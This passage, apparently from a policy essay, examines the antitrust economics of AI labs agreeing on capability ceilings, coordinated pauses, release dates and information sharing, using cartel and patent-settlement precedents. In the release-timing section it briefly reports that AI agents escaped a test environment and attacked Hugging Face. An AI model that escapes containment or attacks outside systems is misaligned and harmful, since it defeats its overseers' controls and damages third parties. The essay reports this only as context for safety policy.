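The labs have to weigh these savings against lost revenue, which the standard model of quality competition suggests could be large. Avner Shaked and John Sutton published the model in 1982, and Jean Tirole's textbook *The Theory of Industrial Organization* gives a simpler version. In Tirole's version, all customers prefer the better product but differ in how much they would pay for quality. A customer with taste θ values a product of quality s at θ × s, and buys one unit from whichever firm offers the larger difference between value and price. Suppose tastes are spread evenly from 0.5 to 1.5 and serving a customer costs nothing.

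Suppose the leader's quality is 22 and the follower's is 10. If they charge pL and pF, the customer who is indifferent between them has a taste of (pL − pF)/12, where 12 is the gap in quality. Everyone with a stronger taste buys from the leader. Each firm sets the price that maximises its own revenue given the other's price, which gives

pL = (pF + 18)/2 and pF = (pL − 6)/2.

Both conditions hold only when the leader charges 10 and the follower charges 2. The leader then serves five-sixths of the customers and earns 8.33 per unit of customers (10 × 5/6), while the follower earns 0.33.

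If a ceiling caps the leader's quality at 13, the gap shrinks from 12 to 3, and both prices fall in proportion, to 2.5 and 0.5. The leader still serves five-sixths of the market, but its revenue falls to 2.08, so it gains from the ceiling only if it saves more than 6.25 in research costs. The follower also loses revenue, even though the ceiling does not affect its product, because it could charge 2 only when its rival was charging 10. If the ceiling were 10, the two products would be identical and competition would drive both prices down to cost, which is zero here.

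Customers as a group are worse off despite lower prices. About a third gain because they pay less and cared little about the lost quality, but the rest lose more in quality than they save. Total customer surplus, the value customers receive minus the price they pay, falls from 12.17 to 10.54.

The result reverses if the pact holds back the follower. Suppose that without a pact the follower would improve from 10 to 19 while the leader stayed at 22. The gap would shrink from 12 to 3, and prices would fall. A pact that froze both labs at their current levels would keep prices four times as high as they would be without it.

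| | Qualities (leader, follower) | Prices | Revenues | Customer surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Starting position, or a freeze** | 22, 10 | 10, 2 | 8.33, 0.33 | 12.17 |
| **Leader capped at 13** | 13, 10 | 2.5, 0.5 | 2.08, 0.08 | 10.54 |
| **Follower catches up** | 22, 19 | 2.5, 0.5 | 2.08, 0.08 | 19.54 |

In this model, labs that wanted to soften price competition would therefore choose a ceiling that kept their models' capabilities apart. A fixed limit on the most capable models narrows the gap, because followers can keep improving after the leader reaches the limit. A limit on the rate of improvement would keep prices higher if the follower had been closing the gap, and lower if the leader had been pulling away.

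If improving from 13 to 22 costs more than the threshold of 6.25, a leader whose rival will stay at 10 would not spend the money even without a pact. The leader needs a pact only if it is racing to avoid being overtaken. Suppose that 22 is the best quality anyone can reach, and that reaching it would cost the leader 7 but the follower only 5, because the follower has learned from the leader's work. If the follower gets there first, the leader's revenue drops to 0.25. If the leader gets there first, it earns 8.33 − 7 = 1.33, and the follower has no reason to match it, since identical products would earn nothing. The leader therefore goes ahead, but a ceiling at 13 would leave it with 2.08, which is 0.75 more. The follower would give up the chance to overtake and earn 1.25 after costs, so it would want something in return for signing.

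The model simplifies real AI markets in important ways. It fixes the number of sales, whereas better AI systems attract new customers and lead existing ones to use them more. It also leaves out the cost of serving customers and includes only two labs. Finally, it assumes that the labs keep competing on price. If they restrained prices as well, a ceiling that made their products similar would not necessarily make them cheap.

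### Competition on whatever remains free

Semicollusion occurs when firms collude on one dimension, such as research, while competing on another, such as price. Economists have mostly studied firms that collude on price and compete in the investments they make beforehand. Chaim Fershtman and Neil Gandal showed in *Disadvantageous Semicollusion* (1994) that such firms can earn less than if they had not colluded. Each invests more in capacity or research to claim a larger share of the collusive profit, and together they may spend more than the collusion brings in.

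Suppose, for example, that two firms will divide a collusive profit of 12 in proportion to what each has spent on capacity. Each does best by spending 3, so each receives 6 and keeps 3. If each would have earned 4 without collusion, fixing the price leaves each firm worse off by 1.

Andrew Brod and Ram Shivakumar added research spillovers in *Advantageous Semi-Collusion* (1999). When part of one firm's research benefits its rival, each firm tends to do too little research, and the prospect of a collusive price can encourage it to do more. Brod and Shivakumar found that semicollusion could then benefit the firms and, in some cases, their customers.

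A capability ceiling would reverse the roles of research and price, since the labs would hold back on the first and remain free to compete on the second. They could still lose profits by spending their savings from training on discounts, free use, advertising or faster service, some of which would benefit customers. The size of the savings would also depend on spillovers. A ceiling could save the labs a great deal where research mainly takes customers from rivals, because each lab then spends more on it than the labs as a group would choose. It would save them less where rivals quickly copy discoveries, because the labs may already be spending less than they would jointly prefer. This analysis extends the reasoning of the two papers, neither of which covers a common limit on quality. Research joint ventures, whose members share research but sell separately, are a closer comparison.

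### The AdBlue tanks

Competition authorities have acted at least twice against rival carmakers that allegedly held back technical improvements in pollution control. In July 2021, the European Commission found that Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group had colluded over diesel exhaust cleaning. Their cars injected AdBlue, a urea solution, into the exhaust to remove nitrogen oxides. Using more AdBlue can make the exhaust cleaner but empties the AdBlue tank sooner.

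According to *Case AT.40178* (2021), a letter from the European Commission's competition department to the companies, they coordinated the sizes of their AdBlue tanks and the distance a car could travel between refills between June 2009 and October 2014. They also exchanged information about the average consumption they assumed. Together, these can limit how well a car cleans its exhaust, though none is itself such a limit. In an invented example, a 16-litre tank that has to last 16,000 kilometres limits the car to one litre of AdBlue per 1,000 kilometres, even if 1.5 litres would clean the exhaust better. A limit on training compute would similarly restrict quality by restricting an input.

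European law already set minimum standards for these emissions. EUbusiness' *EU fines Daimler, VW EUR 875m for colluding on emissions cleaning* (2021) reported that Margrethe Vestager, then the competition commissioner, said the companies had the technology to do better but avoided competing on its full potential. Each company had less reason to fear that a rival would exceed the legal minimum and make its own cars look dirty. The companies replied that their technical meetings were not about anything they competed on. According to Portolano Cavallo's *For the first time the European Commission fines car manufacturers for collusion*, the Commission answered that carmakers advertise their environmental performance, and that internal documents showed the companies thought refilling mattered to customers.

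The Commission did not need to show that anyone had fixed a price because, as Wolters Kluwer's *Uncharted legal territory?*, a legal analysis of the decision, explained, the EU treaty expressly lists limiting technical development among the restrictions it prohibits. The Commission treated the conduct as an infringement "by object", meaning that the conduct was by its very nature capable of restricting competition. It therefore did not have to prove the agreement's effects, or even that the companies had carried it out.

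The Commission fined Volkswagen €502 million and BMW nearly €373 million, about €875 million in total. It had reduced both fines by 20% because it had never before based a cartel decision solely on a restriction of technical development. Daimler avoided a fine of about €727 million because it had revealed the cartel. The Commission had also investigated the companies over particulate filters for petrol cars, but dropped that part of the case for lack of evidence.

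BMW disputed that the talks had done any harm. In *Antitrust investigation against automotive manufacturers*, BMW Group said that they had not influenced its product decisions. It said it had built tanks well above the sizes agreed in the working groups and fitted most of its vehicles with two. It also said that the talks were not secret and were meant to persuade the petroleum industry to build places to refill. BMW had an obvious interest in this account, but it added that the Commission's decision explicitly recognised the larger tanks. If the account is right, BMW broke the pact and still paid nearly €373 million for joining it. The size of the fines is therefore a poor measure of how much dirtier the cars became.

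The competition department did not object when the companies also worked together to develop a software platform for AdBlue dosing, standardise the filler neck so that every bottle would fit, and write common quality requirements for parts. The AI labs can learn as much from the department's reasons as from the infringement itself. The requirements for parts were minimums, so each company could set stricter ones. The joint work on liquid systems left each company free to develop other technology and bring it to market. The companies could discuss how much AdBlue drivers would need if they shared the underlying data only in anonymised and aggregated form. Most of these reasons depend on each company being free to go beyond what was agreed. A capability ceiling fails that test because its purpose is to stop the parties from going further.

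### The American smog case

The US Justice Department had brought a similar case in January 1969 against General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association. It alleged that they had conspired since 1953 to hold back pollution controls. TIME's *Autos Cooperation or Conspiracy* described the main example, a device costing $5 to $10 that feeds unburned petrol from the crankcase back into the engine. The companies fitted it to all cars from the 1963 models on. The government alleged that they could have done so a year earlier but agreed to wait.

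The government also alleged that executives had falsely claimed it was "technologically impossible" to fit new exhaust controls to all 1966 models, and that the companies then fitted them only because outside firms had developed similar devices. If this is true, competition from outsiders ended the restraint, as it ended many of the cartels Levenstein and Suslow studied. The government itself had encouraged the carmakers to work together on pollution, and Chrysler warned that the charges would discourage such cooperation.

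No court decided whether the carmakers had conspired. A grand jury heard evidence for eighteen months and returned no indictment. The civil case ended in October 1969 with a consent decree, a settlement that a court approves and can enforce. The carmakers refused to accept any admission of liability, according to the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California in *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Ass'n* (1970). Private claimants later sued for damages, but they conceded that proof of any specific delay was not at issue, according to *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution*, a ruling in those suits. The case is therefore weak evidence that a pact among rivals slowed an industry, though it is good evidence of what the government considered unlawful.

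The 1969 decree barred the companies from sharing confidential information about emission technology and from conspiring to present a united front to regulators, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *United States v. Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association of the United States, Inc* (1982). A revised version, the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California's *Modified Final Judgment* (1982), barred them from agreeing to delay installing pollution controls or to "restrain individual decisions as to installation dates". It still allowed them to enter into lawful agreements for joint research and to carry out an agreement that the Justice Department had approved in writing. The European Commission later drew a similar line between developing technology together and deciding together when to use it.

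### How far the comparison holds

A capability ceiling would resemble the carmakers' alleged agreement in form, since rivals in both cases accept a common limit on a characteristic of their products, but the two differ in how they treat the public's interest. The carmakers allegedly held back a safety benefit. Their customers lost something, but much of the harm fell on people who breathed the exhaust and had no say in the purchase. Under a capability ceiling, the labs would hold back something customers want in order to protect the public.

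This difference matters a great deal to whether a ceiling is a good idea, but less to whether it restricts competition. In one respect, the case against a ceiling is stronger than the European Commission's case against the carmakers. The Commission had to argue that drivers cared about exhaust cleaning and AdBlue refills, while AI labs' customers clearly care how capable the models are.

The labs can reply that a ceiling would last only until they met its safety conditions, while the AdBlue agreement had no safety purpose. Zuckerberg drew a related distinction. As the French technology site Clubic paraphrased him, giving up on building better cars is very different from declining to sell faster ones until they are safe. A ceiling on a dangerous-capability test could respect this distinction, but a ceiling on training compute could not fully do so, because it would hold back better models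 along with more dangerous ones.

The precedents apply most closely to an agreement about safety itself. Clubic reports that Roger Alford, a Notre Dame law professor and formerly the second-ranking official in the Justice Department's antitrust division, warned that a collective agreement not to deploy safety measures could expose the labs to charges of quality fixing. Quality fixing is an agreement among rivals not to improve their products beyond a common level.

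No lab has proposed such an agreement, but a common safety standard could turn into one. Suppose the labs agree to test every new model for at least 30 days before release. Any lab may test for longer, but that delays its revenue, and each lab would rather not test for longer than its rivals. If the labs also told one another how long they planned to test, each could stop at 30 days without worrying that a competitor would advertise 60. The minimum would then act as a maximum, much as the legal emissions standard did for the carmakers. This could happen alongside a capability ceiling, in which case the labs would be restraining both capability and safety.

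### Does a ceiling reduce output?

Antitrust economists usually ask first whether an agreement reduces output. John Bergmayer, legal director of the advocacy group Public Knowledge, told reporters that the effect on output matters more to these economists than the stated intention, and that the labs had put themselves in a difficult position by calling for a slowdown. The labs could have described their goal as developing common safety protocols, with slower releases as a consequence. That description would not change how many models reach customers, but an agreement that really was about protocols would let each lab set its own pace.

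Whether a ceiling reduces output depends on what counts as output. In the quality model above, the same number of customers buy a product with or without the ceiling, so sales don't fall. But the value of what they receive, before subtracting the price, falls from 20.83 to 12.71. The output restrictions that Holland & Knight warned about include limits on quality and pace as well as quantity. By that standard, a binding ceiling reduces output in the short run, even if it also makes the product cheaper.

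David Lawrence, former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, takes a longer view. According to Clubic, he argues that agreements which prevent catastrophic risk increase output and promote competition, and that the ancillary restraints doctrine protects them. The doctrine allows a restraint that is secondary to a legitimate collaboration and reasonably necessary for it, so it would help less if the slowdown were the agreement's main purpose. How a court would treat the safety defence is a separate question from whether his economic claim is true.

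The claim can be true if the ceiling makes a catastrophe sufficiently less likely. Suppose the industry would produce 100 units of output a year for ten years, and a ceiling reduces this by 10% for the first two years, a loss of 20 units. Suppose a catastrophe at the end of the second year would halve output for the remaining eight, losing 400 units. The ceiling then raises expected output if it lowers the probability of catastrophe by more than 5 percentage points (20/400). If the catastrophe would shut the industry down, the threshold falls to 2.5 points.

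This calculation leaves out harm to people outside the industry, which is the main reason to fear a catastrophe. Including that harm would strengthen the case for a ceiling as public policy, but the case would no longer be about the output of AI models. The argument could also easily be used to justify almost any restraint, because the worse the assumed catastrophe, the less a ceiling has to lower the risk to seem to expand output. Lawrence's argument therefore needs evidence that the particular ceiling would lower the risk, and a ceiling might lower it very little if a capable developer outside the pact could ignore it. A narrower ceiling would not have to lower the risk as much. If a limit on a single dangerous skill reduced output by 2% for the same two years, it would have to lower the probability of the first catastrophe by only 1 percentage point.

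## Coordinated pauses and release dates

A capability ceiling limits how good a model may be. Labs could also agree on when to train or release their models, which would leave each lab free to build as good a model as it likes but delay customers' access to it. Such an agreement could give researchers time to find and fix a fault, but it could also weaken one of the main ways labs compete.

### Seven weeks at the top

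The research organisation Epoch AI combines scores from more than 50 benchmarks into a capabilities index. OpenAI's GPT-4 led this index for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024, the first of 17 models to lead between then and June 2026. These models led for a median of about seven weeks, and OpenAI's o1 led the longest, at 98 days.

These figures count models, so they overstate how often one lab displaced another. OpenAI's o1 took the lead from OpenAI's o1-mini, and GPT-5 lost it after 61 days to GPT-5 Pro. Epoch also treats any increase in the score as a change of leader, even one well within the margin of error. On 5 February 2026, for example, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Codex. Their scores, 155.55 and 155.85, are too close to say which was better.

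When a model's lead is short, even a brief delay can use up much of it. A lab that expects its new model to lead for seven weeks loses more than half of that time if it waits four weeks and its rivals do not. The commercial loss is probably smaller, because many customers won't switch suppliers every time the ranking changes.

### Why firms launch early

A firm may launch before its product is ready because it fears that a rival will launch first. *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology* (Fudenberg and Tirole, 1985) analyses this problem for two firms that would both profit from waiting.

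Suppose two labs each have a model that needs more work. The first to launch earns £40 million if it launches in month 4, rising steadily to a maximum of £80 million in month 8. The second to launch earns £40 million. If both wait and launch together in month 12, each earns £70 million. Waiting is risky because the other lab would earn more by launching alone in month 8. But if one lab plans to launch in month 8, the other would rather launch in month 7, which gives the first a reason to launch in month 6, and so on back to month 4, when launching first earns no more than launching second. Each lab then earns £40 million, so each would gain another £30 million from an agreement to wait.

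If a joint launch in month 12 earned each lab £90 million, neither would gain by launching early. Both could wait without an agreement or fear of retaliation, but they might still race if each expected the other to, as in the assurance game. Fudenberg and Tirole also found that competition to be first makes two firms' profits equal, but that this does not generally hold with more than two firms.

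A firm that is far enough ahead may not need to hurry. Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues showed in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* that even a tiny head start can discourage rivals from competing if they cannot leapfrog the leader. The frequent changes at the top of Epoch's index suggest that leapfrogging is still fairly easy in AI.

A new model also takes customers from the lab's own old one. Economists call this the replacement effect, and it gives an established firm a reason to delay. If the old model earns £80 million a month and the new one would earn £100 million, launching adds only £20 million. But if a rival's launch is about to cut the old model's earnings to £30 million, and the new model would still earn £100 million, launching adds £70 million. Competition removes much of the reason to wait, and an agreement to release more slowly would restore it.

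The film industry shows how firms behave when they compete mainly on dates. *Seasonality and Competition in Time* (Einav, 2002) covers 1,956 films released in the United States between 1985 and 1999. Ticket prices hardly varied, and the average film took almost 40% of its box-office revenue in its first week. Distributors announced a specific date about five months ahead on average, and about six for the biggest films, partly to deter rivals from choosing it. They changed the date at least once for more than 60% of films. Belleflamme (2015) compared the contest to a game of chicken, in which every studio wants releases spaced out but none wants to be the one that moves.

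Einav (2010), in *Not All Rivals Look Alike*, estimated that the studios released too many films around big holiday weekends despite knowing one another's plans, and that moving some by a week or two would have raised box-office revenue. This is some evidence that published launch dates are not enough for rivals to coordinate well. However, the studios may also have misjudged demand or followed tradition, as Einav's earlier paper suggested. The comparison with AI is also limited because studios that space out their films still release the same number, whereas labs that lengthen the time between models release fewer.

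### From two months to six

In an invented example, two equally capable labs each release a new model every two months. They alternate, so customers get a better model every month. Each release costs £100 million in final training, testing and marketing. The labs then agree to each release only every six months. Each lab goes from six releases a year to two and saves £400 million a year.

Customers wait longer for improvements the labs have already made. If the labs still alternate, a new model arrives every three months instead of every month, and the average age of the best model on sale rises from half a month to a month and a half. According to Epoch AI, the highest score on its index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, an extra month's delay leaves customers about 1.2 points further behind what the labs could offer.

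| Release schedule | Joint cost per year | Average age of best model | Index points withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Every two months, alternating** | £1.2 billion | 0.5 months | 0.6 |
| **Every six months, alternating** | £400 million | 1.5 months | 1.8 |
| **Every six months, same day** | £400 million | 3 months | 3.5 |

Under the alternating six-month schedule, the labs together save £800 million a year. Customers as a group lose more than this if an extra index point is worth more than about £57 million a month to them. If the labs also release on the same day, their savings stay the same, but the threshold drops to about £23 million a month because customers wait longer. The labs might prefer a common date anyway, since neither would spend three months at a time behind the other.

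Neither lab would want to slow down alone. If one began releasing models every six months while the other kept releasing them every two, the faster lab could have the better model for five months out of every six.

The example assumes that research continues at full speed between releases. If the pact also halved the rate of improvement, customers would be another 7 points behind after one year and 14 after two. But a pact that delayed only releases would do less for safety, because the labs would have more capable models internally for longer before releasing them. The agents that attacked Hugging Face escaped from a test environment, and a later release date would not have stopped them. Restricting training would address this danger more directly, but it would leave customers further behind.

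### Coordinated pausing, step by step

A coordinated pause is an arrangement under which several labs stop specified training or release when a trigger occurs. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett set out a detailed version in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023). As Felstead describes their scheme, it works like this:

1. Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training and fine-tuning it. The developer also stops work on similar models, stops deploying them, and does not publish related research.
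3. The other developers receive notice that someone has discovered a model with dangerous capabilities.
4. They also stop developing and deploying similar models, and they too hold back related research.
5. During the pause, researchers analyse the dangerous capability and developers put safety precautions in place.
6. Developers resume the paused work only if it meets certain safety thresholds.

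A coordinated pause differs from an ordinary product recall because other developers have to stop too. Suppose lab A discovers that its new model can break into well-defended computer networks. Lab B, which has built a similar model, has to stop as well, even though it has seen no such behaviour. There are good safety reasons for this. B's model may have the same ability without B knowing, and A has less reason to hide a failure if B can't overtake it during the repair.

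The same rule weakens competition to build safer models. If B's model is safer, B would normally gain customers while A fixed its own. Under the rule, B loses that reward and A is protected from losing business over its failure. A lab that had fallen behind could benefit from failing a test, because its failure would make the leader pause too.

Alaga and Schuett considered four versions of the scheme, which differ mainly in how far one lab's failure binds the others:

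| Version | Commitment | Effect on a rival when one lab fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Voluntary pausing** | None, although the public may press labs to pause | It may carry on |
| **Pausing agreement** | The labs promise one another to commission tests, report failures and pause | It must pause or break its contract with the other labs |
| **Common auditor** | Each lab separately promises the same auditor that it will pause | It must pause when the auditor reports the failure |
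| **Legal duty** | Laws or regulations require pauses | It must pause if the law covers it, whether or not it agreed to |

A voluntary scheme binds rivals the least, and it probably works worst when a pause is expensive. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, describes a 2023 open letter in which the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, asked all labs to pause training for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no lab paused. Felstead argues that this was because no lab could be confident that the others would follow. OpenAI's later pause shows that a lab will sometimes pause alone, at least briefly and after a serious accident.

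A common auditor affects output much as a direct agreement does. When one lab's model fails, all the labs have to pause, even though none has promised the others anything. However, an auditor could prevent some abuses by applying the test without regard to which lab would benefit, and by telling the labs which kind of model to stop working on without naming the model that failed.

Only a legal duty to pause can bind a lab that does not want to take part. This could make a pause more effective, since developers outside a pact can undermine it. A legal duty also takes the decision to pause away from the labs, although they could still lobby over the terms. How courts would classify contractual pauses is a separate problem.

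### How a safety pause could become collusive

Anthropic has acknowledged that a credible pause needs to specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates". If the labs leave these terms open, they can use a pause to protect their profits.

A vague trigger would let labs pause when it suited them commercially. A lab whose next model was late, for instance, could argue that recent results were alarming enough for everyone to stop. OpenAI's charter has a similarly vague trigger. In it, OpenAI promises to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence (systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work) before OpenAI does. Felstead objected that the charter does not define such a project or explain what counts as close. A numerical test threshold, set before anyone knows which lab will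 reach it first, would be harder to manipulate.

A joint pause without an end date gives the labs too little reason to repair the fault quickly. If their existing models together earn £80 million a month, and the paused models would raise this to £90 million, each month of delay costs the labs only £10 million, while their customers go without the whole improvement. A lab that had to pause alone would have much more reason to hurry, because its rivals would be taking its customers. Amodei's proposed waiting period avoids this problem because it ends on a known date. But a fixed period can end before anyone has repaired the fault, so someone other than the labs may need the power to extend a safety pause.

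The scope of the halt also matters, because "similar" in Alaga and Schuett's scheme could cover one training method or almost every model that competes with the one that failed. The other labs could instead run the test that A's model failed and carry on if their own models passed. This would preserve B's reward for building a safer product, but the test might miss the danger. A few weeks' halt for retesting is easier to justify on safety grounds than one that lasts until A has finished its repair.

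Labs could also soften competition just by knowing when a rival will launch. In the earlier example, each lab launched in month 4 because it feared that the other would go first. If both knew that neither would launch before month 12, they could wait and earn £70 million each, even without agreeing on quality or price. Notice of a failed test provides some of this information, because rivals learn from it that one competitor will be delayed. Dates that labs exchange privately help only the labs, unlike film release dates, which studios announce publicly and cinema-goers can also use.

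### Paying a rival to stay out

Agreements to delay generic drugs are the closest precedent for an arrangement that changes only when a product reaches the market. In 2003, Solvay Pharmaceuticals obtained a patent for AndroGel, a treatment for low testosterone. According to *Federal Trade Commission v. Actavis Inc* (2020), a summary by the United Nations trade body UNCTAD, Actavis and another company applied to sell generic versions, and Solvay sued them for infringing the patent. The companies settled, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two US antitrust agencies, later challenged the settlement.

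The U.S. Supreme Court's *Federal Trade Commission v. Actavis, Inc.* (2013) explains the basic form of such a deal, in which the patent holder pays the company it has accused of infringement to stay out of the market. Lawyers call this a reverse payment because one would expect the accused company to pay. The National Law Review reported that the lower court had held the AndroGel settlement immune from antitrust law because the settlement let generic competition begin before the patent expired.

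The Supreme Court disagreed, holding that these settlements can violate antitrust law even if the generic arrives before the patent expires. It refused to presume them unlawful and did not decide whether the AndroGel settlement was illegal, but sent the case back for a court to judge under the rule of reason. *US Supreme Court Rules That Reverse Payments in Hatch-Waxman Litigation*, a summary by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, quotes the Court's account of how such a deal can work. The two companies keep the price at the monopoly level and divide the profit, so both gain and "the consumer loses".

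The FTC (2010) estimated that settlements with a payment kept generics off the market nearly 17 months longer, on average, than those without one, and cost American consumers $3.5 billion a year. The two groups of drugs may have differed in other ways, and the FTC was campaigning against these deals. But ProMarket reported that two academic economists, Eric Helland and Seth Seabury, also found that the deals delayed generic entry.

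Defenders of patent settlements compare launch dates with patent expiry instead. FDA Law Blog's *New Report on Patent Litigation Settlements Says That They Are Critically Necessary* (2025) describes research by the IQVIA Institute, which found that products in one group of settlements launched an average of 64 months before the patent expired. The research estimated total savings from patent settlements since the *Actavis* decision at $423 billion. Both sets of findings could be right, because a generic can launch years before the patent expires but later than it would have without the payment.

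The Court's decision seems to have changed what companies agreed to. According to the Center for Biosimilars' *FTC Report Shows a Drop in Potentially Anticompetitive Drug Settlements*, the FTC counted 40 potentially anticompetitive deals in the 2012 financial year and 14 in the report it issued in 2017. The FTC's chairman credited the ruling for the drop. Companies could still settle their disputes, so the threat of legal action did not end all cooperation.

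The comparison with AI has limits. Solvay had a patent, which, if valid, gave it a right to keep copies off the market for a time. No lab has a comparable right to stop a rival from releasing a model, so labs that agreed on a delay could not defend it as a compromise over such a right. But a coordinated pause need not involve any payment, because each lab delays its launch in return for the others delaying theirs. That leaves no transfer of money for an investigator to find. A pause in AI might also protect people from a new danger, whereas keeping generics off the market does not, because they copy a drug that patients already take.

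The FTC's method could still help to judge a pause. The FTC compared settlements with and without a payment, and an investigator could likewise compare joint pauses with pauses that labs took alone after similar faults. If the joint pauses were much longer, the labs might have been protecting their profits. But the solo pauses might also have been too short, because a lab that pauses alone may cut its repairs short for fear of being overtaken.

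## Sharing training plans and test results

Sharing training plans and test results can soften competition between rival labs, much as sharing launch dates can. But labs could also help prevent accidents at other labs by sharing some information, such as a prompt that defeats a model's safeguards. Some information has both effects, because the results of testing a model for dangerous skills also show rivals how good the model is.

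### How information helps rivals collude

The OECD's *Information Sharing in Competition Policy* (2026), a background note for competition authorities, applies Stigler's account of collusion to information exchanges. An exchange is risky if it helps rivals agree on terms, detect cheating or respond to it.

Reaching an understanding is hard when each firm has to guess what the other will do. Suppose two labs each choose between a small training run and a large one. If both choose small, each earns a profit of £50 million, and if both choose large, each earns £20 million. If only one chooses large, it earns £40 million, because its extra sales don't cover the extra cost, and the other earns £10 million. A lab then prefers the small run only if it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to choose small too. A lab that puts the chance at 40% would choose large, but if it learns that its rival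 has booked only enough computers for a small run, it will choose small as well. Customers then get two weaker models, even though neither lab has agreed to anything or threatened anyone.

A lab's statement that it plans a small training run might not convince its rival, because a lab planning a large run would also want its rival to expect a small one. It would then earn £40 million instead of £20 million. An invoice for the computers would be more convincing.

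Shared information can also give rivals a reference point. Labs that wanted to slow down would have to settle on how much, which they might never do without a common measure. If they all reported scores on the same test, an annual increase of ten points could become the expected pace without anyone proposing it. The OECD cites research by Joseph Harrington and Lixin Ye showing that firms can collude by coordinating their list prices, even when customers negotiate the final price. A reference point can therefore help rivals coordinate even if it doesn't cover everything that customers care about.

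Once rivals are holding back, sharing information helps them detect defection sooner. With the profits of 10, 5 and 2 from the earlier defection example, if labs learn of a secret training run only when the model appears nine months later, a lab will keep holding back only if it discounts future profit at less than about 5% a month. If labs share computing figures and learn of the run within three months, the limit rises to about 17%. A lab that saw a one-in-ten chance each month of a new technology ending the arrangement would defect with the nine-month lag but comply with the three-month lag. Labs could also use the figures to tell whether a surprisingly good model came from an oversized run or a better idea, which would help prevent false alarms.

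However, knowing more about a rival can make a firm compete harder. In the example above, a lab that learns its rival has booked the large run will book one too. In *Racing to the Precipice*, a 2013 model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, AI developers took greater risks when they knew more about one another's capabilities. Sharing training plans could therefore hurt customers by helping labs relax when they are level, and hurt the public by making labs hurry when one is close behind another.

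### Which information is most useful to a cartel

In a mid-1990s study for the European Commission, Kai-Uwe Kühn and Xavier Vives set out distinctions that competition authorities still use. Information about future conduct is usually more dangerous than information about the past, figures for individual firms more dangerous than totals, and private exchanges more dangerous than publication. In *Fighting collusion by regulating communication between firms*, Kühn (2001) argued that authorities should target communication that is likely to help collusion and can be restricted with little harm to efficiency.

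Future plans matter most because rivals can still respond to them. If competitors learn that a lab plans to start a training run in March, they may change what they do in February. The lab's computing bill from three years ago is of little use to them, although a more recent bill could still help them detect a defection. How quickly information loses its competitive value depends on how quickly the industry moves. A fuel price is out of date after three months, but a training record of the same age may concern an unreleased model.

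Totals hide individual conduct only if enough firms contribute to them. If two labs report that they used 100 units of computation between them, a lab that used 40 knows that the other used 60. With three labs, a lab can no longer work out how much each rival used. But if each was supposed to use at most 30, a total of 110 still shows that at least one exceeded the limit, and the others could resume racing without knowing who was responsible. The OECD reports a similar result from a model by Yu Awaya and Vijay Krishna, in which total sales figures can support almost perfect collusion when firms can infer enough from them.

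Publishing information can reduce the risk of collusion because customers may use it too. A published price helps them find a cheaper seller, which gives sellers a reason to cut prices. A figure that labs exchange privately has no such effect. But publication is not a reliable safeguard, particularly if the information is more useful to rivals than to customers. For example, few customers would change supplier on learning when a training run had started.

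Even unverified claims can help firms collude. In a model by David Spector that the OECD describes, reliable sales figures arrive late, and firms exchange unverified figures in the meantime so they can correct an imbalance in market shares early, without a price war. Labs might similarly report their computing use each month and let evaluators check the reports later.

The AI market has some of the features that make such exchanges risky. It has few leading firms, entry at the frontier is expensive, and rivals can learn a lot from a disclosure because training is hard to observe from outside. But collusion is easier when products are alike and demand is predictable, whereas frontier models differ in what they do well and the technology changes quickly.

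### Concrete and petrol

Publishing prices can backfire, as it did for ready-mixed concrete in Denmark. Producers posted stable list prices but gave secret discounts that averaged between 25% and 31%, depending on the grade. The Danish competition authority thought builders would bargain harder if they knew what others paid. In October 1993 it decided to collect invoice prices for two grades from 18 production sites in three regions. It published each site's average price roughly every quarter, with a delay of about three months.

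*Government-Assisted Oligopoly Coordination?* (Albaek, Møllgaard and Overgaard, 1997) compared the published prices with costs, demand and capacity. The average price of the two grades rose by 19% between January and October 1994, while consumer prices rose by 1.9%. Actual prices moved closer to list prices, as the authority had hoped, but only because discounts shrank. The authority stopped publishing prices in 1996.

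Rising demand and rising costs are both unconvincing explanations for the price increase, though other causes remain possible. Construction was recovering from a recession, but concrete production in 1994 was still below its 1991 level. In 1987, when output was more than 50% higher than in 1994, plants had used only about 41% of their capacity. Wages and energy prices had barely moved, and cement had become cheaper.

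The regional pattern also suggests that publishing prices raised them. Prices rose most, and converged, around Aarhus, where the sampled plants had almost the whole local market. The increases were much smaller in Copenhagen, where the sample covered only half the plants, and in Northern Jutland, where the sampled plants were too far apart to compete closely. However, the Aarhus region had about 70% of the weight in the national figure of 19%, so that figure mostly reflects one local market. The study also had only seven quarters of data and no comparison group of similar firms whose prices stayed secret.

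Chile provides a better comparison because it introduced disclosure in stages. From 2012, petrol stations had to report their prices to a public website. *Who Benefits from Information Disclosure?* (Luco, 2019) uses the staggered introduction to estimate that disclosure raised stations' margins by 9% on average. A station earning a margin of 10p on a litre sold at £1.50 would therefore earn about 0.9p more.

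Margins rose least, and in some places fell, where drivers searched most for cheap petrol. Luco's model can explain this by two opposing effects of disclosure. It tells more drivers where petrol is cheap, which encourages stations to undercut one another, but it also lets stations notice a rival's price cut sooner, which discourages undercutting. Disclosure has lowered prices in other markets. Itai Ater and Oren Rigbi found that Israeli supermarket prices fell when the government made chains publish them.

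Neither study concerns a safety exchange or a market where quality changes as fast as in AI. But the Danish data were public, three months old and limited to site averages, and prices apparently still rose. A three-month delay therefore would not be enough to make an exchange of information about training harmless. The Chilean results suggest that a private exchange would be worse than a public one, because labs would detect one another's moves sooner and customers would learn nothing.

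### What labs might share

The table below applies Kühn's test to eight kinds of information. The ratings are judgements, since nobody has measured these effects among AI labs. They apply when a lab sends the information directly to its rivals.

| Information | Value for collusion | Value for safety |
|---|---|---|
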